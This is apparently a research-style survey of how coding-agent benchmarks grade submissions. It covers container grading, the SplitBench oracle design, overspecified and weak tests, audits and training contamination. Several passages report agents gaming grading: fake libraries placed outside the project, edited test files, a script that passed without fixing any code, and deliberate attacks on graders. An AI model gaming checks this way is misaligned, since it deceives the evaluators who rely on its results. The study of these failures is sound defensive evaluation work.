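If an agent fixes a date-handling bug with a library it has just installed, the project will work in the agent's container but fail in the fresh one used for grading, where the library is missing. For most mined tasks this is fair, since the reference patch also has to work in the original image, but the agent should know this requirement in advance. Dan and colleagues added such facts to five instructions, for instance that the agent has no network access or that the project needs an exact version of a dependency.

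The loss is more serious when the task requires a running system. Harbor (2026) warns that a grader in a separate container has access only to the files that the harness copies, not to running processes. If the task is to produce a working web server, it needs either a different kind of grader or an instruction to supply a script that starts the server.

A diff also omits the agent's reasoning and commands. A harness should save the transcript separately so researchers can check how the agent reached its answer.

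### Why the agent's own container is a poor place to grade

Grading in the agent's container is simple and preserves everything the agent did. It was Harbor's default in September 2026, although by December Harbor had labelled the separate grader as the default. The drawback is that, besides the test files, the tests need an interpreter, libraries, settings and a program that runs them, and an agent may have changed any of these.

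An agent can break the grading without trying to cheat. Two of the agent programs that Dan and colleagues tried came with their own version of Node, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt part of the project with that version. The grader then crashed because it used the image's version of Node, which could not load the rebuilt part.

An agent can also receive credit for work it has not done. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that left the project's source code untouched and still got full marks from the original grader, which restored the test files but used the rest of the container as it was. Some real agents that could not download a library similarly made a fake one outside the project's files. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling also did it. These submissions passed in the agents' containers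 but failed in clean ones.

Three tasks out of 642 would change a score by about half a percentage point, which is more than the 0.3 points between the best two systems in the same study.

### Resetting and regrading in SWE-Bench Pro V2

The repaired grader in SWE-Bench Pro V2 cleans up before it runs the hidden tests:

1. It restores every file that the test patch changes, and deletes the files that the test patch will create.
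2. It restores other test data that the agent changed, such as fixtures and snapshots. It makes exceptions for the six tasks whose reference patches change fixtures.
3. It removes test files that the agent wrote if they conflict with hidden ones.
4. It removes lock files left by interrupted Git commands, since these can block later commands.
5. It deletes the compiled copies that Python keeps of source files.

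The first step corrected the most visible fault. One task in Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, is to replace an old setting with a new one. Any correct solution also updates an example configuration file that the tests read. The hidden test patch edits the same line of that file, so it failed to apply after an agent had correctly updated the line. Faults like this made 44 runs of Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 fail under the old grader and none under the new one.

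The last step deals with a failure caused by outdated compiled code. Python reuses the compiled copy of a source file if the file's size and modification time match those recorded at compilation. Some agents used `git stash` to set their changes aside and then restore them, perhaps to compare the old and new behaviour. The restored file sometimes had the same size and modification time as the old version, so the grader ran the old compiled code and rejected the solution.

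Dan and colleagues then grade the agent's diff a second time in a fresh container. If the two results differ, they grade the diff twice more in clean containers and take the majority of the three clean results. This procedure also reduces grading errors caused by flaky tests. If a correct solution fails the tests in 5% of runs, independently each time, the full procedure would reject it about 0.7% of the time (3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³).

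The graders of 32 tasks still download dependencies during testing, so these tasks can break when an outside server changes. Using a clean container also doesn't keep out a fake library included in the patch. Dan and colleagues search the patches for signs of fake libraries and check the agents' transcripts for suspicious downloads or changes to installed packages.

### Keeping the expected answers elsewhere

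Even in a fresh container, the grader has to run the agent's code, usually alongside the tests, so the code may be able to read the expected answers or influence the reported results. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) proposes SplitBench, a framework that moves both the answers and the verdict out of the container.

One of their examples is a DeepSWE task about ABS, a small scripting language. The agent has to let programmers select every second character of a text, so that `"abcdef"[::2]` gives `ace`. In the original test file, the input stands next to the expected answer. SplitBench separates them:

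```
the Oracle keeps:                   "ace"
the Oracle sends:                   "abcdef"[::2]
the test container runs the input and returns a value
the Oracle compares that value with "ace"
```

The *Oracle* is a trusted program outside the test container. A small program called an *adapter* runs inside the container, passes the input to the agent's code and returns its output. The Oracle accepts only output that matches its expected value, which the adapter does not have, so a submission cannot pass by falsely reporting that every test has passed.

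SplitBench copies the files the agent changed in the task's directories, except test files and compiled files. It runs each group of tests in a new container without network access, so that one group cannot affect the next. It also limits the size and format of the returned data, in case a submission is designed to disrupt the Oracle. If the code crashes or takes too long, the submission fails. If the container software breaks down, the attempt is invalid and receives no verdict.

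This protection requires a lot of code. Converting the ABS task, which has 12 tests with 109 inputs, took about 300 lines for the adapter and 259 for the Oracle. Houlamy and colleagues therefore had AI agents convert existing benchmarks. One agent wrote each conversion and another looked for faults until it had no more objections. The reviewing agent found something to correct in 173 of the 180 successful conversions, including a security problem in 67.

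The median conversion took just under two hours and cost about $10 at public prices, and all the conversions together cost roughly $3,000. These figures exclude the time and cost of the agents that coordinated the work and of later revisions when the rules changed. The median conversion cost only about as much as three or four attempts by a leading agent at a SWE-Bench Pro V2 task.

### How closely the converted tasks match the originals

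Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and all 113 in DeepSWE. They succeeded with 68 and 112, or 180 of 202. The others failed for these reasons:

| Reason | Terminal-Bench | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs special privileges or system directories | 5 | 0 |
| The result is a running process | 3 | 0 |
| The result lies outside the directories that SplitBench can copy | 2 | 0 |
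| The task sets a speed target | 4 | 0 |
| The task is too large for the framework or the test machine | 5 | 0 |
| The benchmark's own solution fails its tests | 1 | 1 |
| The converting model's safeguards stopped the work | 1 | 0 |

To check the grading, the researchers had two agents attempt the converted tasks and graded the same files with both the original grader and SplitBench. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had accepted a submission even though the tests had crashed. In twelve, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that did not compile. The original grader ran the agent's test files, while SplitBench ran the benchmark's own. The last submission gave different results from run to run.

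The comparison leaves out five tasks that check things a copy of the files does not preserve, such as a running server. The 98.7% figure also excludes seven submissions that SplitBench wrongly rejected because they contained links to other files. If all seven counted as disagreements, the figure would be 98.2%.

Agents passed similar numbers of tasks with the original graders and with SplitBench. In two rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 121 and 120 tasks with the original graders and 118 and 125 with SplitBench. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 both times with the original graders, then 140 and 134 with SplitBench. The 134 might reflect SplitBench's stricter environment, but differences of this size can also arise by chance when an agent solves every task again.

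### Where the protection ends

During conversion, agents wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. This is good evidence of SplitBench's security, but the researchers admitted only conversions that rejected the attacks written against them, so the number accepted had to be zero.

A later test is more informative. Houlamy and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to obtain a pass on each converted task without solving it, once with a general description of SplitBench and once with all the grading code except the hidden answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench rejected 243 of the other 307 and accepted 64. None of the 64 passed through a flaw in SplitBench itself:

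| How the attempt passed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The original tests were too weak | 47 |
| The answers were already public | 12 |
| The submission produced the expected values without the required implementation | 3 |
| The conversion contained an error | 2 |

Better conversions could prevent the last two passes. In one of these tasks, a comment in the Oracle's code revealed the answer, and a human reviewer would probably have noticed it. The three false implementations are harder to exclude, because the Oracle checks the values the code returns but not how it computed them. SplitBench also depends on the containers being secure, and an agent that broke out of one could defeat the whole design.

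Mined benchmarks would probably benefit less than these results suggest. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench still relies on the ordinary test runner for regression tests, which check that existing features work, because there can be thousands of them. Most of SWE-bench's graded tests are regression tests, which it calls pass-to-pass tests. If its conversion took the same shortcut, the Oracle would check the requested repair, but a submission could still hide damage to existing features.

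Some mined tests do not fit SplitBench's design. The Django login test checks that the code makes no database queries and never calls the password hasher. SplitBench cannot verify how a computation ran, because the submitted code controls the environment where queries and calls would be counted. The task could probably be converted only with a weaker test, such as checking whether the login fails, which the old code would also pass.

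Weak tests account for most of the successful attacks, and SplitBench leaves each benchmark's tests unchanged. The 47 passes came from 34 of the 180 tasks. Houlamy and colleagues also ran the same submissions through the original graders, and 40 passed.

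## When the tests misjudge correct and incorrect solutions

A developer who adds tests to a pull request already has a solution. The tests only need to show that this solution works and to catch later changes that break it. They may call a function the developer wrote for that solution, or require the developer's exact wording in an error message. They can also leave some behavior untested, because reviewers read the code too. A mined benchmark uses the same tests to judge solutions the developer never saw.

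Tests can misjudge solutions in two ways. An *overspecified test* rejects a correct solution because it requires a detail that the instruction neither states nor implies. A *weak test* accepts a wrong or incomplete solution. The same test file can have both problems.

Wrong acceptances are easier to prove than wrong rejections, because one additional test can show that an accepted patch has a bug. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a rejection is inconclusive by itself, since the patch may be wrong or may be correct but have failed an unfair test. Somebody has to compare the patch with an instruction written in ordinary prose to find out which.

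### Details that only the tests contain

Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The task pylint-4551 is based on an issue in which a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

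The developers put part of their solution in a new function, `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, but the issue never mentions that name. If a model solves the problem inside an existing function or picks a different name, the import fails and Python runs none of the tests in the file. Jimenez and colleagues used a log search to exclude such tasks. It should have caught this one but didn't, and the people who screened Verified also missed it.

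In sympy-18199, the tests check more than the issue describes. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The issue reports that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` does not return zero, which is a solution because 17 × 17 is divisible by 17. Adding a check for this case would resolve the issue.

The original pull request closed three issues and, among other changes, made the function work when *p* is not prime. The instruction contains only the issue about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

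OpenAI first called the pylint tests "narrow" and the SymPy tests "wide". It later renamed the categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", which better indicate how to repair each task. The pylint test could check the finished diagram instead of the helper function, and the SymPy instruction could include the two missing issues.

### OpenAI's audits of Verified and Pro

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

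The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Narrow tests affected 35.5%, wide tests affected 18.8%, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but the breakdown does not fully support this.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks in Verified. The researchers chose these because a strong model had trouble with them, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble. Dan and colleagues observe that faulty tasks account for a growing share of failures as agents improve, so any audit of the hardest remaining tasks will find many. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, which is a minimum because it did not cover the other 362 tasks. It also provides little evidence about weak tests, which make a task easier to pass and so less likely to be chosen for the audit.

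OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026 after a second audit, which it describes in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and picked out 286 that looked faulty. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

- AI agents with access to each repository ran tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated the investigation several times, and a researcher then made the final decision.
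- Five software engineers read each task. They formed an opinion from the instruction, the tests and the reference patch before they looked at the automated analysis, and passed on disagreements for further review.

| | Verified, February 2026 | Pro, agents and a researcher, July 2026 | Pro, engineers, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 | 286 |
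| Tasks judged flawed | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the reviewed tasks | 59.4% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| Share of the benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

The July percentages describe the whole public benchmark, so they are more useful than the 59.4%. They could still be too low, because the filter may have missed faulty tasks among the other 445. They could also be too high, because engineers who know that a filter selected the tasks they are reviewing may be more likely to find fault.

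OpenAI's category of "broken" tasks also covers both kinds of error. It includes tasks with overly strict tests, tests that check too little of the requested feature, and incomplete or misleading instructions. The engineers considered insufficient checking the main problem in 9.4% of Pro's tasks, while the agents considered it the main problem in 4.1%.

Models have passed some of the tasks that the agents judged broken. If they had failed all of them, no score on Pro could exceed 72.6%, but the best had already reached 80.3%. Some of those passes presumably came from weak tests, and others from models that guessed the missing details or remembered them from training.

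### Two model judges and a four-point scale

Six engineers per task is a lot of labour, and a new benchmark needs the whole review again. Aggarwal and Hu set out in November 2026 to detect overspecified tests from the task's text alone. They imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the instruction, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Each developer writes a correct fix. A language model has to judge whether all of these fixes would pass the fail-to-pass tests, and gives a score from 1 to 4:

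| Score | What the tests require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the instruction describes | The issue says that clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test expects an empty queue |
| 2 | Something a careful reader would infer | The issue says that 2.5 rounds to the wrong number, and the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | One of several valid results | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test expects one exact message |
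| 4 | A particular way of writing the fix | The issue is about saving a user, and the test calls a private helper function |

Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score each task separately. They receive the instruction, the names of the fail-to-pass tests and the test patch, but not the repository or the reference patch. A task counts as overspecified only if both models give it a 3 or 4.

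To measure the judges' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu assembled 344 tasks, using earlier evidence to classify them as overspecified or fair. The overspecified examples were 112 tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified, where all three reviewers thought the tests might reject valid solutions, and 75 Pro tasks whose overly strict tests other researchers had since repaired. The fair examples were 157 Verified tasks that all three reviewers had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 agents had solved, with patches that differed from one another.

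Aggarwal and Hu developed the judges' prompt on 138 of these tasks and tested it once on the other 206. The judges flagged 89% of the overspecified tasks and 4% of the fair ones. They did better on the tasks left out of Verified (97%) than on the Pro tasks (78%), whose longer instructions state more of the details that the tests check. Claude Opus 5.5 alone matched the pair on both measures, while GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the fair tasks.

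The judges flagged 117 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 public Pro tasks (35%) across the full benchmarks. On average, the top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others. The judges flagged harder tasks more often, but difficulty cannot explain the whole gap. Among tasks that reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes, agents solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

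### Grading failed patches again

The judges only read text, so Aggarwal and Hu checked the judges' verdicts by running code. They collected 2,186 patches that the top 30 agents had written for flagged tasks. Each patch had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but broken no pass-to-pass tests. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the tests to accept other reasonable solutions. The new tests still had to reject the unpatched code and accept the reference patch and the agents' patches that had passed before.

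With the relaxed tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed. In django-11790, for example, the task is to restore the HTML attribute that limits the length of a login form's username field. The original test requires the program to store the limit as the number 255. Many agents stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page. When the test was changed to check the page instead, 22 of the 23 failed patches passed.

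Loosening any test lets more patches pass, even if the test was fair. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered. When the model was allowed to leave the tests unchanged, it did so for all 79 tasks.

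The comparison supports the flags, but some of the 61% are probably wrong patches as well. The issue behind pylint-4661 is a request for Pylint to stop keeping data in its own folder in the user's home directory and to follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The original test requires the separate directory for temporary cached files, and all of the top 30 agents failed it. All 30 pass the relaxed test, but so would a patch that used `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. The model that rewrote the tests was also one of the two judges, so its agreement with the flags is not independent evidence.

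If every newly passing patch counted as a success, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 of Verified's 500 tasks, with a median of 45. Aggarwal and Hu present these gains as an upper limit. They did not repeat the experiment on Pro, where they also had no tasks known to be fair, so the evidence for the 35% figure is weaker than the evidence for the 23% figure.

### Hidden names and the leaderboard

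Missing names and file paths are easier to detect mechanically than unstated behaviour. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) describes an audit that lists every name, path and fixed value each graded test depends on and classifies each by whether the agent could have known it. On held-out examples, 89.2% of the audit's findings were correct and it found 92.9% of the cases.

Ding applied it to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of 98 tasks from seven projects in five languages. Many tasks build on earlier ones, and the average task changes 27.4 files. In 25 tasks, at least one test depended on a name or path that the instruction did not state and an agent could not infer.

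Such a dependency can also break tests that don't contain it, because one unknown name can stop a whole group of files from compiling. Groups with a hidden name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. To check that the names were responsible, Ding removed one hidden name at a time from the reference solution. The tests stopped compiling in 126 of 128 cases, even though the rest of the solution was correct.

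Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of the 35 published runs, because the same missing information had hurt most agents. It did shift scores within individual projects, where the tests had favoured agents that reproduced the original names.

Overspecified tests distort agents' scores much more than their broad order. In Aggarwal and Hu's results, 28 of the top 30 agents on Verified would change rank if all the newly passing patches counted, but the five leading agents would all still finish in the top seven, and the six lowest would stay in the bottom six. Small changes easily reorder neighbours because only 43 tasks separate the first agent from the thirtieth, and several agents are tied.

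Ding also examined four other benchmarks. Where the instructions were release notes or summaries by a language model, a third or more of the tasks had hidden details, compared with almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests. This result is more favourable to screening than Aggarwal and Hu's 23% for Verified, probably because a reader notices a missing function name more easily than an unstated choice of behaviour.

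### Searching for wrong patches that pass

One task in *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, had tests that accepted an incomplete solution. The task required removing a certain kind of declaration across a project. A patch by Claude Opus removed many but left five in one part of the code. The tests did not check that part, so the patch passed. After the builders extended the tests, 5 of 74 checks failed, one for each declaration the model had missed.

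To expose a wrong patch, researchers need a test that the reference patch passes and the model's patch fails. The simplest way to look for one, described in *UTBoost* (2025), is to have a language model write additional test cases for each task. Anyone can then run them on later submissions. This approach identified 26 tasks in Verified whose original tests were insufficient.

PatchDiff, the method in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, generates tests to find an input on which a particular model patch behaves differently from the reference patch. A difference does not necessarily mean the model's patch is wrong, because the issue may allow both results. When people reviewed patches with differences, they could confirm only 28.6% as incorrect and could not judge most of them either way.

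Wang, Pradel and Liu's firmest result does not depend on generated tests. They also ran the developers' tests in files that SWE-bench does not run, and found that 7.8% of all the patches from three agents had been counted as correct but failed the full suite.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthen the tests before they see any agent's answer. They first trace which code matters to the change and add tests for the parts that no test runs. A language model then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, such as the special case for "save10" in the discount-code task. The system writes new tests to reject these patches.

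This added useful tests to 251 of Verified's 500 tasks. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The highest score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The conference slides for *SWE-ABS* (2026) report that the top five agents lost 14.56 percentage points on average, compared with 0.70 points under UTBoost's tests, and that all 30 agents changed rank.

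### Checking each success against the instruction

Tests based on the reference patch can introduce the opposite error. If that patch returns a list in alphabetical order, a new test may demand the same order even though nobody asked for it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, try to prevent this by deriving each test from the instruction and using the reference patch only to check it. Their system, TestJack, examines one successful attempt at a time:

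1. It prepares three copies of the project, one with the model's patch, one with the reference patch and one with neither.
2. An AI agent breaks the instruction into separate requirements and notes which of them the existing tests cover.
3. The agent searches the model's patch for code that the tests never run, answers tailored to the known tests, and other mistakes.
4. For each suspected mistake, it writes a test that must pass with the reference patch and fail with the model's patch.
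5. A second agent decides whether the instruction requires the tested behaviour, without using the reference patch as a guide. If it does not, the test is discarded.

A patch loses its pass if at least one test survives all five steps. The DeepSWE task about the scripting language ABS provides an example. Besides selecting parts of a list in steps, a program should be able to assign new values to them. The command `a[::-1] = a` should reverse a list by writing its own values back in the opposite order:

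```
start:            [1, 2, 3]
correct result:   [3, 2, 1]
model's result:   [1, 2, 1]
```

The model's patch changed the list while reading from it. It copied the first value into the last position, then read that position again and got 1 instead of 3. The official tests used a separate list for the new values, so the mistake did not affect the test results.

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 successful attempts by recent models on five benchmarks and overturned 1,545 of them (34.4%). These are the results for the three largest:

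| Benchmark | Successful attempts | Overturned | Resolved rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |

DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its builders wrote the tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. But longer and more complex tasks may contain more requirements that a patch can miss and an auditor can find, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that the tests are worse than Verified's.

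It is also hard to distinguish a missed requirement from a choice the task leaves open. In a reduced version of the method, the researchers audited only a few attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others. This version overturned 64% of DeepSWE's successes, but the full audit confirmed only about half of those decisions. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague instructions.

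TestJack also assumes that the benchmark's behaviours fit inside one another, where ⊆ means "is contained in":

```
what the tests check ⊆ what the instruction requires ⊆ what the reference patch does
```

The second relation explains why it is dangerous to copy expectations from the reference patch, which includes choices that the instruction leaves open. The first relation fails whenever a test is overspecified, which Aggarwal and Hu estimate happens in about a quarter of Verified and a third of Pro. TestJack does not re-examine failed attempts, so its corrections can only lower a score.

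### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of wrong passes on Verified range from under 8% to more than 25%. Much of this range probably comes from differences in the standards the studies apply. *SWE-Proof* (2026) uses the strictest standard, overturning a pass when an audit finds that the patch is not equivalent to the reference patch.

| Study | Why a passing patch loses its pass | Share of passing patches |
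|---|---|---|
| TestJack | It violates a requirement of the instruction | 7.6% |
| SWE-ABS | It fails a new test based on the reference patch | 19.8% |
| SWE-Proof | It behaves differently from the reference patch | 26.8% |

The studies used different agents, so the comparison is rough. But Yao and colleagues also ran both SWE-ABS and TestJack on the same attempts, using DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks, and TestJack's full audit confirmed only 50.4% of SWE-ABS's rejections. If the question is whether a model did what the instruction asked, 7.6% is therefore probably closer to the truth than 26.8%, although a stronger auditor might find mistakes that TestJack missed.

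Project maintainers apply an even broader standard. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that passed the tests and were written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The estimate allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Maintainers can refuse code that works, so the estimate does not mean that half the patches fail to solve the issue. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, could not respond to feedback.

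Datacurve estimates that Pro's tests reject 24% of correct solutions and accept 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve used a language model to classify solutions as correct or wrong, and the sample was small. It also has an interest in the result because its own benchmark, DeepSWE, competes with Pro.

These rates are hard to reconcile with TestJack's. The two studies divide by different totals: Datacurve's 8.5% is a share of all wrong solutions, while TestJack's 29.2% is a share of all passes. To compare them, let *c* be the share of attempts that are correct. In TestJack's Pro runs 51.4% of attempts passed, so Datacurve's rates would give

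```
0.76 × c  +  0.085 × (1 − c)  =  0.514,    so c is about 0.64
wrong share of passes  =  0.085 × 0.36 / 0.514,    or about 6%
```

That is about a fifth of TestJack's figure. The gap may be partly because the studies used different attempts and Datacurve's sample was small, but the two model judges probably also differ on what the instructions require. Datacurve's study is evidence that Pro's tests accept some incorrect solutions and reject some correct ones, and TestJack is evidence of at least one of these errors, but neither study establishes how often they occur.

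### When an unstated requirement is fair

No instruction can list everything a good solution must do. If every function in a project raises the same type of error for invalid input, a new function should do so too, and a test can fairly check this even if the issue does not state it. Such a test scores 2 on Aggarwal and Hu's scale. A reasonable rule is that an unstated requirement is fair if an agent could discover it in the before tree and the existing code leaves only one sensible choice. By this rule the pylint-4551 test is unfair, because an agent could not discover the name `get_annotation` in the before tree.

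Sometimes a test rejects a fix that follows the pattern of the existing code. In django-16667, a form for entering dates crashes when given an extremely large year. Stopping the crash would resolve the issue as written, but the test requires the exact result `0-0-0`. For other invalid dates, the form already returns whatever the user submitted, so a fix that did the same here would be sensible but would fail the test.

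An auditor needs to see the repository to decide such cases reliably. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access so that they could tell real gaps in an instruction from details that can be found in nearby code. Aggarwal and Hu's judges had no access, and the researchers acknowledge that this can lead the judges to flag problems that don't exist and miss ones that do.

Tests that require a detail most developers would choose, but some would not, are harder to classify. Aggarwal and Hu tell their judges to flag them, because a reasonable solution would still fail. Their four false flags in the validation test were of this type, including a fixed order for a list without duplicates and an exact error message, yet nearly all the top agents passed. The 23% figure for Verified therefore includes some tasks that agents would rarely fail because of the flagged detail.

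Adding the missing details to the instruction can make a task fairer but may also give away the answer. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) offers a scale for how much a piece of added text reveals, which could apply to pylint-4551 as follows:

| Level | What the text reveals | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names and locations | The tests call `get_annotation` in `pylint.pyreverse.utils` |
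| 1 | Visible behaviour | The function returns the type hint of a variable |
| 2 | The method | It finds the assignment, then looks up the matching parameter |
| 3 | Nearly the whole solution | A line-by-line description of the code |

Level 0 would prevent the import error and leave the programming problem intact. When a test requires an arbitrary result, loosening the test is often better than adding text to the instruction. One *Longtail-SWE* test originally required a description supplied as a list of characters to be stored as a different type of text, which the instruction did not ask for. After the builders removed that check and kept the one for the stated behaviour, three previously failing patches by Claude Opus passed.

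*Senior SWE-Bench*, from Snorkel AI, deliberately leaves more out of its instructions. The company argues that experienced engineers receive short, informal requests and should know a project's habits without being told. It cites a SWE-Bench Pro instruction of about 6,000 characters with 39 code symbols as far too detailed. The tests in *Senior SWE-Bench* may check important practices that the instructions omit. An AI agent follows recipes by human experts to write tests for each submitted solution, so that the tests don't depend on names missing from the instructions. This allows more realistic instructions, but two correct solutions may get different tests, and the fairness of the grade depends partly on the agent that writes them.

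## Solutions already seen in training

A model can pass a task without working out the fix if its training data contained the fix. Mined benchmarks are especially prone to this *training contamination* because their solutions were public before the benchmarks existed. A solution can enter training data by at least five routes:

- Later versions of the project. Every Django release since June 2019 that includes the login fix also contains its two added lines.
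- The discussion. Augustin's ticket proposes the same two lines.
- Release notes and documentation, which describe new features by name.
- The published dataset. Each row of SWE-bench puts the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests side by side.
- Other people's solutions. Aggarwal and Hu could collect thousands of patches by leaderboard agents, and so could anyone who gathers training data.

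Outsiders can rarely check a model's training data for copies of a benchmark, because few companies publish that data. The training data for StarCoder, a model for writing code, is public. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports that another team searched this data and found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in it.

For other models, researchers have to infer from answers what a model has learned. It helps to separate three things that it might know:

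| Knowledge of | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The project | Django's login code is in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` | Finding the right file quickly, as a regular contributor would |
| The fix | The new check also covers a missing password | Writing the solution without working it out |
| The benchmark entry | The identifier django__django-11451 belongs to this issue and patch | Recalling the solution or the hidden tests from the identifier |

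A model that knows the project has ordinary expertise, although its score is then a poor guide to how it performs on unfamiliar code. If it already knows the fix or the benchmark entry, the task no longer serves its purpose. Many of the experiments below cannot distinguish between these three kinds of knowledge.

### OpenAI's questioning of three models

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which stops a form from creating new records. The issue does not specify a parameter of that name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and then implemented it. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes for Django 4.1, the version that introduced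 the parameter.

Remembering a later version of the project was enough to pass this overspecified test, because the name was the only thing the model could not have worked out. OpenAI does not say how many of the other 30 solutions show similar recall, and some may be lucky guesses. Even if memory explains all 31, they make up only 6.2% of Verified, although memory may also have helped on tasks that could be solved without it.

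To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified. The three were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI chose them to exclude reasoning models and acknowledges that they probably differ in ability. For each task, the procedure was as follows:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, the issue text, the reference patch and the tests.
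2. It questioned the model over 15 turns. It could change the general instructions, the question and even the opening words of the model's answer, and it adapted its approach to earlier replies.
3. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
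5. OpenAI's researchers read the strong cases that they went on to publish.

The fourth step matters because the questioner could see the answer and could have revealed parts of it in any of the 15 turns.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 produced its misplaced version of the Django login fix and named the correct file and method. The question had given it the task's identifier and most of the issue's title, which mentions the missing username. The question didn't mention the check for a missing password, but the model could have learned that from Augustin's ticket as easily as from the patch.

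Claude Opus 4.5 received the identifier of an Astropy task and a description of its topic, which was to stop converting a certain kind of data automatically. It named the file and the function, then exactly quoted a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it. This is strong evidence that the model had memorised Astropy's code, but weaker evidence that it knew the fix, although OpenAI presents it as recall of the fix. The quoted lines come from the original code and the fix deletes them, and the prompt had already identified the behaviour that the developers removed.

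Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier django__django-11099. It described the issue, in which Django accepts usernames that end in a line break, and reproduced both changed lines with the correct line numbers. This is the clearest of the three cases because the question did not mention the topic. But the identifier contains the number of the original pull request, so the model may have learned the answer from GitHub rather than from the benchmark.

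The transcripts show that all three models had memorised something relevant, but OpenAI does not report a rate for any of them. It also does not report a trial on tasks too new to be in the training data, which would have shown how often a good guess gets a "strong" rating. The company found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete patch.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts revealed each Verified issue to a model piece by piece and looked for correct details that they had not supplied. For every model, they found clear signs of leakage in more than 65% of tasks, though this figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it might have guessed. In more than 18% of tasks, the model recalled parts of the patch or the tests.

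### Finding the faulty file without the code

Another way to test for memory is to withhold information that a model should need. For *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025), the researchers gave ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed the change. OpenAI's o3 did best:

| Tasks | Number | Correct file | Correct file if the issue names no path or import |
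|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer tasks from the same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 55% | 47% |

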